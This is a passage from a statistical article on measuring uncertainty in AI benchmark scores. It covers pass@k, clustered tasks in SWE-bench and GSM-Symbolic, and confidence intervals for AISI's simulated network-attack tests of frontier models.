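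The choice of target can decide whether a difference between two models is significant. Suppose model A always solves 18 of 30 problems, and model B always solves 15 of those 18 and nothing else. A is certainly better on this set. But the models differ on only three problems, and the exact McNemar test from the last section gives a p-value of 0.25, so nobody can be confident that A would do better on another 30 problems.

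An evaluator sees only the results of the attempts, not the model's chance of solving each problem. A model with a 50% chance of solving a problem will fail all four attempts about 6% of the time. If every problem had four passes or four failures, the benchmark formula above would give a standard error of zero, the same fault that the normal interval has for 20 passes out of 20.

Hariri and colleagues avoid this with a Bayesian calculation. They apply a separate uniform prior to each problem, which adds one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure per problem. For the 50% example, this gives a standard error of 2.6 points instead of zero. The weakness is that the prior adds 60 imaginary results across the 30 problems, when there are only 120 real ones. A model that passed all 120 attempts would get an estimate of 83%, with an interval of roughly 78 to 88%.

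Hariri and colleagues prove that their estimate ranks models in the same order as the plain average. They also give a factor for converting the uncertainty back to the plain average's scale, which makes the standard error 3.9 points in the 50% example. An evaluator with only four attempts should report the plain average with the converted standard error, not the 83%.

They name a winner between two models only if the two intervals don't overlap. This rule is easy to apply but stricter than necessary. When the two models have equal standard errors, it requires a gap of 3.9 standard errors, while an ordinary 5% test on the difference requires 2.8.

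Ye offers a firmer guarantee, with intervals that contain the true value at least 95% of the time for any number of problems and attempts and any set of success rates. The guarantee holds simultaneously for many summaries, such as the share of problems the model solves at least half the time. By contrast, a simple bootstrap, which Ye calls the default in practice, fell short of its stated coverage in 41 of 135 simulated settings. But on real data with up to 128 attempts per problem, Ye's intervals were wider than those of an existing method with a weaker guarantee. The main comparisons also use 32 to 512 attempts, so they provide little evidence about a test with four attempts.

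### Treating the problems as a sample

Most people who read a mathematics score want to know how good the model is at mathematics, and the 30 problems matter to them only as examples. Miller therefore treats the problems as draws from a larger population. On this view, four answers to one question are not four independent draws, so Miller calls the pooled standard error inconsistent. Ye agrees that performance on the larger population is the right target when the problems are meant to represent one.

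MathArena's own results contain a good example of the two targets coming apart. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using the scores of human contestants to allow for any change in difficulty. Many models did 10 to 20 points better on the 2024 problems than their 2025 results would predict, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, did about 40 points better. The likely reason is that the older problems were in the training data. The 2024 scores were accurate for the 2024 problems, and more attempts would have confirmed them, but they were a poor guide to the next year's paper. (The 2025 paper was not perfectly clean either. Similar versions of eight of its 30 problems were already online, though mostly the easier ones.)

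As with the other biases described in the first section, no sampling interval would have shown this advantage on the older problems.

The population that the problems represent also needs careful definition. Contest organisers choose problems deliberately rather than at random, usually aiming for a spread from easy to hard. Next year's paper will therefore probably have a similar mix, and a model's score may vary less than the generalized formula suggests. But one committee sets the whole paper, and a hard year lowers the score on many problems at once, which makes the score vary more. Thirty problems from one contest can't show which effect is larger.

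Other contests draw their problems from different populations. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.5% on AIME and 58.1% on CMIMC, a far larger gap than one would expect from either contest's interval. Balunovic and colleagues found that models finish in a similar order, with rank correlations above 80% between AIME, HMMT and CMIMC, and concluded that results from one contest carry over well to similar contests. But the order of the top models can still change when the correlation across many models is high. GPT-5 came first on AIME and CMIMC but sixth on HMMT.

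Scores on the smallest sets depend a lot on the choice of problems. Balunovic and colleagues had human experts grade proofs for the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, each marked out of 7. GPT-5 came first with 16 points out of 42, nearly 3 ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Problem | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| P2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
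| P3 | 1.8 | 5.0 | −3.2 |
| P4 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| P5 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| P6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Treating the six differences as a sample, with the multiplier of 2.57 for six observations, gives a 95% interval of about 13 points either side of GPT-5's lead. One more problem like P3 could have put Gemini ahead.

In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the MathArena team warns that its proof contests are too small to compare models reliably and can only track the field's progress. That progress has been fast. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad and 97% on both AIME and HMMT, so the 30-problem contests no longer separate the best models.

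The team responded by building harder sets, including Apex, which has only 12 problems. GPT-5.5 solves about 80% of them, but the main table of scores gives no intervals. If most of the variance is between problems, a 95% interval for the model's accuracy on similar problems would have a half-width of about 23 points.

Apex consists of problems that every model the team tried in August 2025 had failed to solve. A model that solves a problem one time in four will still fail four attempts in a row 32% of the time, so some of these failures may have been bad luck. If the team ran the same models again, their scores would probably rise a little. The team did not use newer models in the selection, so their scores don't have this bias.

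### Mixed models

NIST's report compares ways of estimating benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, using results from 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). The simplest method divides the standard deviation of the results by $\sqrt{n}$. NIST explains that this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

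Keller and colleagues also tried generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In the simplest form, the chance $p_{mi}$ that model $m$ answers item $i$ correctly is:

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m + b_i, \qquad b_i \sim N(0, \tau^2)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the item's easiness, and $\tau$ is the spread of easiness across items. Generalized accuracy is the average of $p_{mi}$ over the bell curve of possible items, including those not in the benchmark.

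This simple form assumes that the items are independent draws from one population, with easiness normally distributed on the log-odds scale. It also assumes that each item has the same easiness for every model, and that attempts at the same item are independent once ability and easiness are known. More elaborate versions can relax some of these assumptions, for example by letting the spread differ between models, but they have more parameters to estimate.

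In return, the mixed model gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, with nearly the same central estimates as the simpler methods. NIST says that this holds when the model is well specified, and that evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data. Such checks are more useful with 22 models and a large benchmark than with one model and 30 contest problems. With so little data, a bell curve of problem difficulties would be hard to tell apart from two separate groups, one easy and one nearly impossible, so the extra precision would depend mostly on assuming that shape.

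Some evidence suggests that one easiness per item is a fair approximation. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* collected more than 120 runs, in several groups, by models of the GPT-5 generation. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, and 140 of those were solved by runs from two or more groups, so if one model could solve a problem, another usually could too.

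The mixed models also show where the variance lies. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on judging whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic task, models gave more consistent results on each table question, but their success varied more between questions. For a single model with a pass rate of 83%, $B$ and $W$ must add up to 0.14 on either task, so a larger $B$ means a smaller $W$. Extra attempts per question would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the logic task, while extra questions would reduce it more on the table task.

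### When people set the scale

Comparing a model with people can add a third source of random variation. *Watson & Holmes*, the 37-question benchmark from the first section, is based on a detective board game in which players receive evidence gradually and answer open-ended questions. The researchers report that AI models rose from the bottom quarter of the human comparison group to about the top 5% over nine months of 2025.

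The researchers placed GPT-5 at the 98th percentile, with a lower limit at the 86th that allows for chance variation in its runs, the questions and the people tested. If these three sources of variation are independent, their variances add, so the largest contributes most to the total uncertainty.

Five people are very few for placing anyone at the 98th percentile. Even if a model beat all five, that result alone would show with 95% confidence only that the model is above the 55th percentile, because a model at the 55th percentile would beat five random people about 5% of the time. A higher estimate requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution of human scores. Extra runs of the model don't reduce this uncertainty, and extra questions stop helping beyond a certain point.

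The finding that models improved during 2025 depends less on the human sample than the "top 5%" claim does. Every model was compared with the same five people, so an unusually strong or weak group would shift every model's percentile in the same direction.

### What pass@k hides

Many reports replace the average over attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For an item that the model solves with probability $p$, this is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that solves a problem one time in five has a pass@4 of 59% and a pass@12 of 93%. Evaluators who have made $N$ attempts and seen $c$ successes usually estimate it by the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain a success:

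$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

A model that always solves the same 15 of 30 problems has the same average score as one that solves each problem half the time, but the two would be very different to use.

| | Always solves half | Solves each half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 50% | 50% |
| At least one of four attempts correct (pass@4) | 50% | 94% |
| All four attempts correct | 50% | 6% |

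If a user can check answers easily, for example by running a program or a proof checker, the second model is much more useful because the user can discard the failures. Someone who needs a single answer and can't check it gains nothing from the 94%. Pass@k doesn't distinguish a model that succeeds reliably from one that succeeds occasionally, so the average and the share of problems solved every time should appear next to it.

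OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, from January 2025, reports that the model completed 21% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges when given 12 attempts at each. If that means at least one success in 12, the average pass rate could be anywhere from under 2%, if each solved task was solved only once, to 21%, if every attempt at those tasks succeeded. One success may be enough for judging danger, since an attacker can keep trying, but a reader can't tell from the 21% whether the attacker would need one attempt or a dozen.

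The same document labels some results for laboratory tasks as both a success rate over ten attempts and "pass@10". They can't be both, because with ten attempts at one task, pass@10 is 100% after any success and 0% otherwise, and the table includes values such as 10% and 20%. It also includes 17%, 83% and 92%, which are impossible with ten attempts but match 2, 10 and 11 successes out of 12. Reporting the number of successes and attempts would have prevented both confusions.

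Pass@k is also a noisy way to rank models when $k$ is close to the number of attempts. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, four attempts give a pass@4 estimate of 100% about a third of the time and 0% otherwise. In the 80-run experiment by Hariri and colleagues, rankings by pass@k took about 70 runs to settle on HMMT, compared with 44 for rankings by average score, and on AIME they often failed to settle. The comparison somewhat favours the average, because the reference ranking was based on average scores. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can solve a problem within eight tries might still accept the extra noise of pass@8.

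With a very large $k$, pass@k depends on which problems a model has any chance of solving. A single success proves that the model can solve a problem, but it can't be proven unable to, however many times it fails. Ye shows that when $k$ is far above the number of attempts and some problems remain unsolved, the results give a useful lower bound on pass@k but an upper bound close to 100%. Epoch AI's 165 out of 290, or 57%, is a lower bound of this kind for the models of that time. A ceiling such as the 70% in its title requires a further assumption about how success rates on the unsolved problems are distributed.

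## Forty coding tasks drawn from a few repositories

Running a coding agent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified is expensive, so evaluators often use a small subset. The 500 tasks are spread unevenly across 12 open-source Python repositories. *SWE-Proof* (2026) counts 231 tasks from Django and 44 from Sphinx. Two subsets of the same size can therefore cover very different numbers of repositories.

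One such subset, SWE-bench Verified Mini, has 50 tasks and needs 5 GB of storage instead of 130 GB. The task names in *SWE-Replay* (2026) suggest that all 50 come from Django and Sphinx. A random draw of 50 would normally include about 22 tasks from the other ten repositories, although *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a Princeton leaderboard page, describes the subset as random. The best agent on the page, from 2025, solved 72%. The page's error bars show only the range across an agent's runs, and 31 of the 33 entries have a single run.

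Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) use a subset like this in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, where they report that their agent averaged 73.3% on 25 Django and 25 Sphinx tasks.

### How much two repositories are worth

If an agent solved every task in half of all repositories and none in the rest, its score on 20 tasks from each of two repositories could only be 0, 50 or 100%, and the 40 tasks would give no more information than one task from each repository. Real agents are much less extreme, but tasks from one repository share code and testing tools, and some repositories are harder than others.

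The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures how much tasks from one source resemble each other. If $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between sources and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance among tasks within a source, then:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

This is also the correlation between the results of two tasks from the same source. It is 0 if the source makes no difference and 1 if all tasks from a source have the same result.

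Now take $n$ tasks, with $m$ from each source. Each result has variance $\sigma^2$ and a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$ with the $m-1$ others from its source. Adding all the variances and covariances and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective number of tasks, which is the number of independent tasks that would give the same precision.

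Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well this kind of formula predicts the spread of real scores, using public results for 129 agents submitted to SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per task. Qiu estimated $\rho$ from ten randomly chosen submissions, predicted the spread of 40-task scores for the other 119, and compared the predictions with the spread over repeated draws. The typical estimate of $\rho$ was 0.037. With 20 tasks from each of two repositories, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.037 = 1.70$, so a score from the 40 tasks is about as precise as one from 23.5 independent tasks.

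The measured loss was slightly smaller. The standard deviation of the scores was 7.1 points for 40 random tasks and 9.0 points for 40 tasks from two repositories. For the median submission, the second standard deviation was 1.25 times the first. Variance grows with the square of that ratio, so 40 tasks from two repositories give about the same precision as $40/1.25^2$, or about 26, random ones.

| Repositories × tasks from each | Ratio from the design effect | Ratio allowing for finite pools | Measured ratio | Equivalent random tasks |
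|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 5 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 43 |
| 4 × 10 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 33 |
| 2 × 20 | 1.31 | 1.27 | 1.25 | 26 |
| 1 × 40 | 1.57 | 1.24 | 1.16 | 30 |

The simple formula assumes an endless supply of repositories, but only seven have 20 tasks or more. If an evaluator draws $t$ of $T$ eligible repositories and $m$ of the $N$ tasks in each, the variance is:

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)\frac{\sigma_b^2}{t}+\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)\frac{\sigma_w^2}{tm}$$

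Ten repositories have at least five tasks, so drawing eight of them removes 80% of the first term. As a result, five tasks from each of eight repositories give a slightly steadier score than 40 random tasks. Without these finite-pool corrections, the predictions for SWE-bench were 25 to 35% too high.

Scores vary less when the 40 tasks come from one repository than from two, but this is a misleading reason to prefer one. The variation is smaller partly because only Django, Sphinx and the mathematics library SymPy have at least 40 tasks, so tasks from the other nine repositories can never appear. A draw of 40 also takes nearly all of Sphinx's 44 tasks, so different draws from Sphinx share most of their tasks.

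All these figures concern an agent's score on the full 500 tasks. For generalized accuracy, which includes repositories outside the benchmark, the finite-pool corrections no longer apply, and even the full benchmark has only 12 repositories. When repositories contribute different numbers of tasks, the $m$ in the design effect becomes the sum of the squared task counts divided by $n$. Django alone contributes $231^2/500$, or 107, to $m$. With a $\rho$ of 0.037, the 500 tasks therefore give no more precision than about 100 tasks from separate repositories. This figure is rough because 12 repositories are too few to estimate $\rho$ precisely.

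### A hundred problems from ten templates

Clustering is far stronger in GSM-Symbolic, a set of school-level arithmetic problems. Its creators turned existing questions into templates and generated many variants from each template. Qiu tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, on sets of 100 problems, with 16 attempts per problem. The number of templates varied between sets, but the mix of difficulty stayed the same.

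| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ordinary 95% interval | Coverage, resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The ordinary interval stayed between 13 and 14 points wide from end to end in every row, although the true spread more than tripled. With ten templates, it contained the model's score on the whole pool only about half the time. (The 0.99 in the first row is above 0.95 because 100 templates are a large share of the 250 available, so the scores vary less than the ordinary formula assumes.)

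About three quarters of the variance lay between templates. With a $\rho$ of 0.74, ten problems from each of ten templates have a design effect of 7.7 and give about as much information as 13 independent problems. Adding variants barely helps, as with extra attempts at the same contest problems. Going from five problems per template to ten lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%. The effective number of problems cannot exceed the number of templates divided by $\rho$, which is 13.5 here, no matter how many variants the evaluator adds.

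Other benchmarks built from rules or templates have the same problem. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions generated from each of its rules. The intraclass correlation averaged 0.90 over 30 models, so the benchmark gives about as much information as 130 independent questions. At a score of 75%, correcting for this correlation increases the half-width from 1.2 to 7.5 points. Three leading models scored within a point of each other, so the benchmark cannot separate them.

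### Clustered standard errors

An evaluator can also estimate the effect of clustering from the results themselves. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. If $s_i$ is the score on item $i$ and $\bar s$ the average, the formula is:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

It adds up the deviations within each source $c$ before squaring them. If the items in a source tend to do well or badly together, their deviations accumulate and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

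Miller compared the two standard errors on three benchmarks, using results from Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column is calculated from the ratios.

| Benchmark | Questions | Sources | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
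| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 700 |

Miller suggests printing the number of sources next to the number of questions, which would warn readers about subsets like SWE-bench Verified Mini.

Correcting for shared sources sometimes makes little difference. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested how much AI judges' verdicts depend on the wording of the prompt, using items that often shared a source. In one task, 250 items came from 50 topics. Resampling whole sources instead of single items changed none of the conclusions. An earlier version of the researchers' script failed to read the source labels for two tasks and printed the item-based interval under the wrong name, which is a good reason to check that software has used the labels.

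Clustered standard errors are reliable only when the tasks come from many repositories. Suppose an agent passes 14 of 20 tasks in one repository and 10 of 20 in another, for an overall score of 60%. The deviations from the overall score add up to +2 in the first repository and −2 in the second, which gives a clustered standard error of $\sqrt{8}/40$, or 7.1 points, smaller than the ordinary standard error of 7.7 points. If the agent had passed 12 tasks in each repository, the clustered standard error would have been zero.

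The formula estimates the variation between repositories from only two scores, which can easily be close together by luck. The $t$ multiplier for two observations is 12.7, the same as for the two fisheries errors. With a small-sample correction to the standard error, it gives a half-width of 127 points, which is useless for a score between 0 and 100.

The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole repositories, has the same weakness. In the example it can only draw the first repository twice, the second twice, or one of each, so its averages are 70, 50 or 60%. Their standard deviation across resamples is again 7.1 points. Even if the two repository scores were unbiased and normally distributed, an interval extending 1.96 of these standard deviations on either side of the average would contain the true rate only about 60% of the time.

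On SWE-bench, Qiu found coverage of 0.91 with eight repositories, 0.82 with four, 0.53 with two and 0.00 with one. With one repository, every redraw is identical, so the interval shrinks to a point. The ordinary interval, which ignores clustering, still had coverage of 0.83 with one repository. Better corrections exist for small numbers of clusters, but none can estimate the variation between repositories from just one.

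### Taking the missing variance from earlier results

The test lacks the information needed to estimate $\rho$, so Qiu proposes estimating it from the results of earlier agents on more repositories, then multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For 24 passes on 40 tasks from two repositories, the ordinary half-width is 15 points. The square root of the design effect is 1.31, which increases the half-width to 20 points, so the interval runs from 40 to 80%.

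With this correction, coverage rose to between 0.94 and 0.95 on the concentrated SWE-bench subsets, even with a single repository. On GSM-Symbolic, where $\rho$ came from problems based on 15 other original questions, coverage was between 0.93 and 0.98. The correction increases the half-width from 12 to 17 points for the top score on the Princeton page, which was 72% of 50 tasks from two repositories.

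Estimating $\rho$ takes few earlier results. With only three SWE-bench submissions, the predicted spread for two repositories was usually within about 13% of the measured spread. A new benchmark has no earlier submissions, so the evaluator would need a pilot. The arithmetic pilot took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for one full evaluation, so a pilot that size makes sense only if the evaluator will reuse its estimate of $\rho$ many times.

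Multiplying the interval's width has no effect for a perfect score, because the ordinary interval for 40 out of 40 has zero width. An evaluator can instead put the effective number of tasks into the Wilson formula. With 23.5 in place of 40, a perfect score gives an interval from 86 to 100%, and a score of 60% gives 40 to 77%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which discusses design effects for safety prompts written from templates, says that this substitution is only a first approximation and that a beta-binomial model, in which every source has its own pass rate, is preferable.

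### The Bayesian clustered model

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version of that model. It has one overall pass rate $\theta$, which is uniform beforehand, and a pass rate $\theta_t$ for each source:

$$\theta_t \sim \text{Beta}\big(d\theta,\; d(1-\theta)\big), \qquad d \sim \text{Gamma}(1,1)$$

Items in source $t$ then pass independently with probability $\theta_t$. The $\theta_t$ stay close to $\theta$ when $d$ is large and can differ widely when it is small. The intraclass correlation in this model is $1/(1+d)$. To compute an interval for $\theta$, the evaluator draws 10,000 random pairs of $\theta$ and $d$, then weights and redraws them as in the Bayesian comparison of two models.

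In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only this method had the right coverage at every size, while clustered standard errors gave too little coverage on small sets. But the simulated data followed the model's assumptions. The researchers also got nearly ideal results with other distributions of the overall pass rate, but they did not vary the distribution of $d$ in these checks.

That distribution matters a lot when there are only two sources. It puts half its weight on values of $d$ below 0.69, which means intraclass correlations above 0.59. This suits arithmetic templates, where $\rho$ was 0.74, but the SWE-bench value of 0.037 requires a $d$ of 26. The prior probability of a $d$ at least that high is about 5 in a trillion, so none of the 10,000 draws is likely to come close. Two repositories can't provide enough evidence to overcome this, so the interval will probably be much wider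 than necessary.

An evaluator could fix this by replacing the Gamma(1,1) prior with one based on earlier agents' results. The Bayesian method would then depend on the same assumption as Qiu's correction, that the new agent's results cluster about as strongly as earlier agents' results. The model also treats the sources as independent draws from one population, and its $\theta$ is an average over sources, so $\theta$ doesn't estimate the score on the 500 tasks, nearly half of which come from Django.

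### Where the correction falls short

The correction works less well for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. On GSM-Symbolic, coverage after widening was only 0.85 with 20 templates and 0.76 with 10. Qiu's estimates of $\rho$ for this measure ranged from 0.00 to 0.61 depending on which questions were in the pilot. Results looked slightly better in a first analysis, but its pilot and test data included harder or easier versions of the same original questions. Qiu advises labelling corrected intervals for pass@k as uncalibrated when $k$ is above 1.

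A good prediction also doesn't prove that shared sources cause the extra spread, because the design effect fits any grouping that explains some of the variance. Qiu showed this with MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems without source labels, by grouping the problems by subject and difficulty. When each test took all the problems from 12 of these groups, the formula predicted a spread 3.14 times the baseline, fairly close to the measured 2.87. But the changing mix of subjects and difficulty caused the extra spread, and the ordinary interval had a coverage of 0.99 once the mix was fixed.

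Difficulty probably explains much of the repository effect on SWE-bench as well. After Qiu adjusted for how often other agents solved each task, the median $\rho$ fell from 0.034 to 0.012.

Drawing tasks from only a few repositories also biases the average score, which was 3 to 4 points too low in Qiu's tests. Each eligible repository had the same chance of selection, so with two repositories Django supplied one seventh of the tasks on average, compared with 46% of the full benchmark. Widening the interval doesn't remove this bias. Weighting the easy, medium and hard groups by their shares of the full benchmark removed most of it. Weighting also reduced the standard deviation to about 5.5 points however many repositories the tasks came from, below the 7.1 points for 40 unweighted random tasks. Evaluators who have earlier results should therefore use them for weighting as well as for error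 bars.

The prediction is for a typical agent, and individual agents differ. For two repositories, the middle half of the submissions had measured ratios between 1.13 and 1.37. Many submissions also share a base model or software, so 129 submissions provide fewer than 129 independent tests of the method. The arithmetic results come from a single model.

Comparing two models requires the intraclass correlation of the differences between their results, which can be very different from that of either model's scores. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimated it for nine pairs of closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, using the benchmark's 14 subjects as sources. The median was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, even this gives a design effect of 1.9. For two pairs, the design effects were 6.7 and 31.5, because the gap between the models came mostly from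 a few subjects. With only 14 subjects, these estimates are imprecise. The gap between two coding agents can also come mostly from a few repositories. On a subset where Sphinx supplies 25 of 50 tasks, an improvement confined to Sphinx raises the score nearly six times as much as on the full benchmark.

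## Ten attempts at one simulated network attack

Clustering is strongest when every attempt in a test is at the same task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs such a test on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. Each attempt produces two results: whether the model finished the attack and how many steps it completed.

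In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a later version of the same model and 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI published no confidence intervals for these scores, but readers can calculate them from the counts alone with the Wilson formula.

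| Model | Finished | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 28% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31 to 83% |

### Is 6 of 10 better than 3 of 10?

One model's first attempt has no connection with another model's first attempt, so the McNemar test for paired results doesn't apply. Fisher's exact test does the same job for independent attempts. The two Mythos checkpoints finished the attack nine times in 20 attempts. If they were equally good, those nine successes would be scattered over the 20 attempts at random. The test adds up the chances of every split at least as uneven as 6 to 3, in either direction:

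$$p = 2\times\frac{\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{10}{k}\binom{10}{9-k}}{\binom{20}{9}} = 2\times\frac{31{,}060}{167{,}960} = 0.37$$

Two equally good checkpoints with nine successes between them would differ by at least this much 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes in 10 attempts for a statistically significant improvement over the older one's 3 in 10. Combining the two Wilson intervals with the statistician Robert Newcombe's method gives an interval for the improvement of −12 to 60 percentage points.

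Suppose the true rates really are 30% and 60%, with an average $\bar p$ of 45%. The number of attempts each model needs for an 80% chance of a significant result is:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{(1.379+0.563)^2}{0.09} \approx 42$$

Fisher's test is stricter than this formula assumes and would need nearly 50 attempts each. With ten each, it would detect the difference only about 12% of the time.

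Running 42 attempts per model is feasible. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of one full-length attempt at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, 42 attempts by each of two models would cost about $7,100, though newer models may cost more.

### One network is one item

These intervals apply only to repeat attempts on the same network, just as the intervals for benchmark accuracy apply only to repeat attempts on the same contest problems. Because only one network was tested, the results contain no information about how much success varies between networks. The formula for generalized accuracy can't be used either, because it divides by $n(n-1)$, which is zero when there is only one item.

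Results can vary widely across AISI's ranges (its name for these simulated networks). The April checkpoint of Mythos Preview never finished a second range, Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones on average, according to The Decoder's reading of AISI's July chart, but failed every attempt at Zero Energy, a harder range described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately planted route to success. Two newer models finished it every time, GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

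(A twelfth attempt by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Leaving it out is reasonable, but long attempts are more exposed to such faults, and an attempt may be long because the model is struggling. Counting it as a failure would lower the bottom of the Wilson interval from 74% to 65%.)

A second range helps compare the two Mythos checkpoints, because the newer one finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. If the April checkpoint also had ten attempts there, an exact test that combines both ranges gives a p-value of about 0.07. That is stronger evidence of improvement than 0.37, but it comes from only two networks, both built for AISI's tests. AISI says it doesn't use the ranges to estimate trends in cyber capability because there are so few of them.

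### What the step count adds

Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in April, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Opus 4.6 never finished, so its pass rate was zero, the same as if it had failed at the first step every time. The step count is worth reporting because it shows progress among models that can't yet finish.

But perhaps hardly any of the attempts ended near the average of 22 steps. The three finished attempts account for 96 of roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only about 2 more than the average for Opus 4.6. About four fifths of the gap between the two models comes from the three finished attempts. The step count therefore mostly reflects the same evidence as the pass rate and isn't independent confirmation.

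The average is also less precise than 32 steps per attempt might suggest. Even if all seven unfinished attempts had stopped at the same point, the standard deviation between attempts would be 6.9 steps. The $t$ interval for ten attempts would then run from 17 to 27, a half-width of 4.9 steps, and any spread among the seven would widen it. The 320 step results are not independent, because the steps form a chain and a model that gets stuck at step 18 also misses the 14 that follow. Treating them as independent would be a serious mistake, giving a half-width of only 1.6 steps.

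In a long chain, small changes in reliability have large effects on the pass rate. If every step were equally hard, a model that got through each one 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its attempts. Raising the per-step success rate to 98.4% would double the pass rate to 60%. The real steps vary in difficulty. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that the curves can't show whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't keep up a long plan.

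The simplest fix is to publish the step count of every attempt. The ten numbers would fit on one line, and readers could see whether the unfinished attempts stopped at the same obstacle or at different ones.

### Limits on tokens and time

AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens. An attempt that runs out of tokens at step 31 counts as a failure in the pass rate but as 31 steps in the average, so a limit can distort the pass rate much more than the average. The April checkpoint was still making progress at the limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens, so its pass rate of 3 in 10 is specific to that limit.

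*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed five attempts by each of five models on The Last Ones. Three models were still improving at the token limit. The newer Mythos checkpoint's average had levelled off below a perfect score, which suggests that its unfinished attempts were stuck rather than short of tokens. The researchers count a curve as level if it rises by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. With five attempts at 32 steps, one extra step in one attempt during the second half of the budget would have exceeded that threshold, so a "plateau" here means that none of the five attempts got any further after 50 million tokens.

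Time limits can change which model looks better. On Zero Energy, the median attempt took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). With a 24-hour limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would have finished at least half of its attempts, while GPT-6 Astra would have finished at most 5 of 11. Without that limit, both scored 100%. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), another set of simulated networks, has a much tighter limit of two hours per task and also limits the number of actions.

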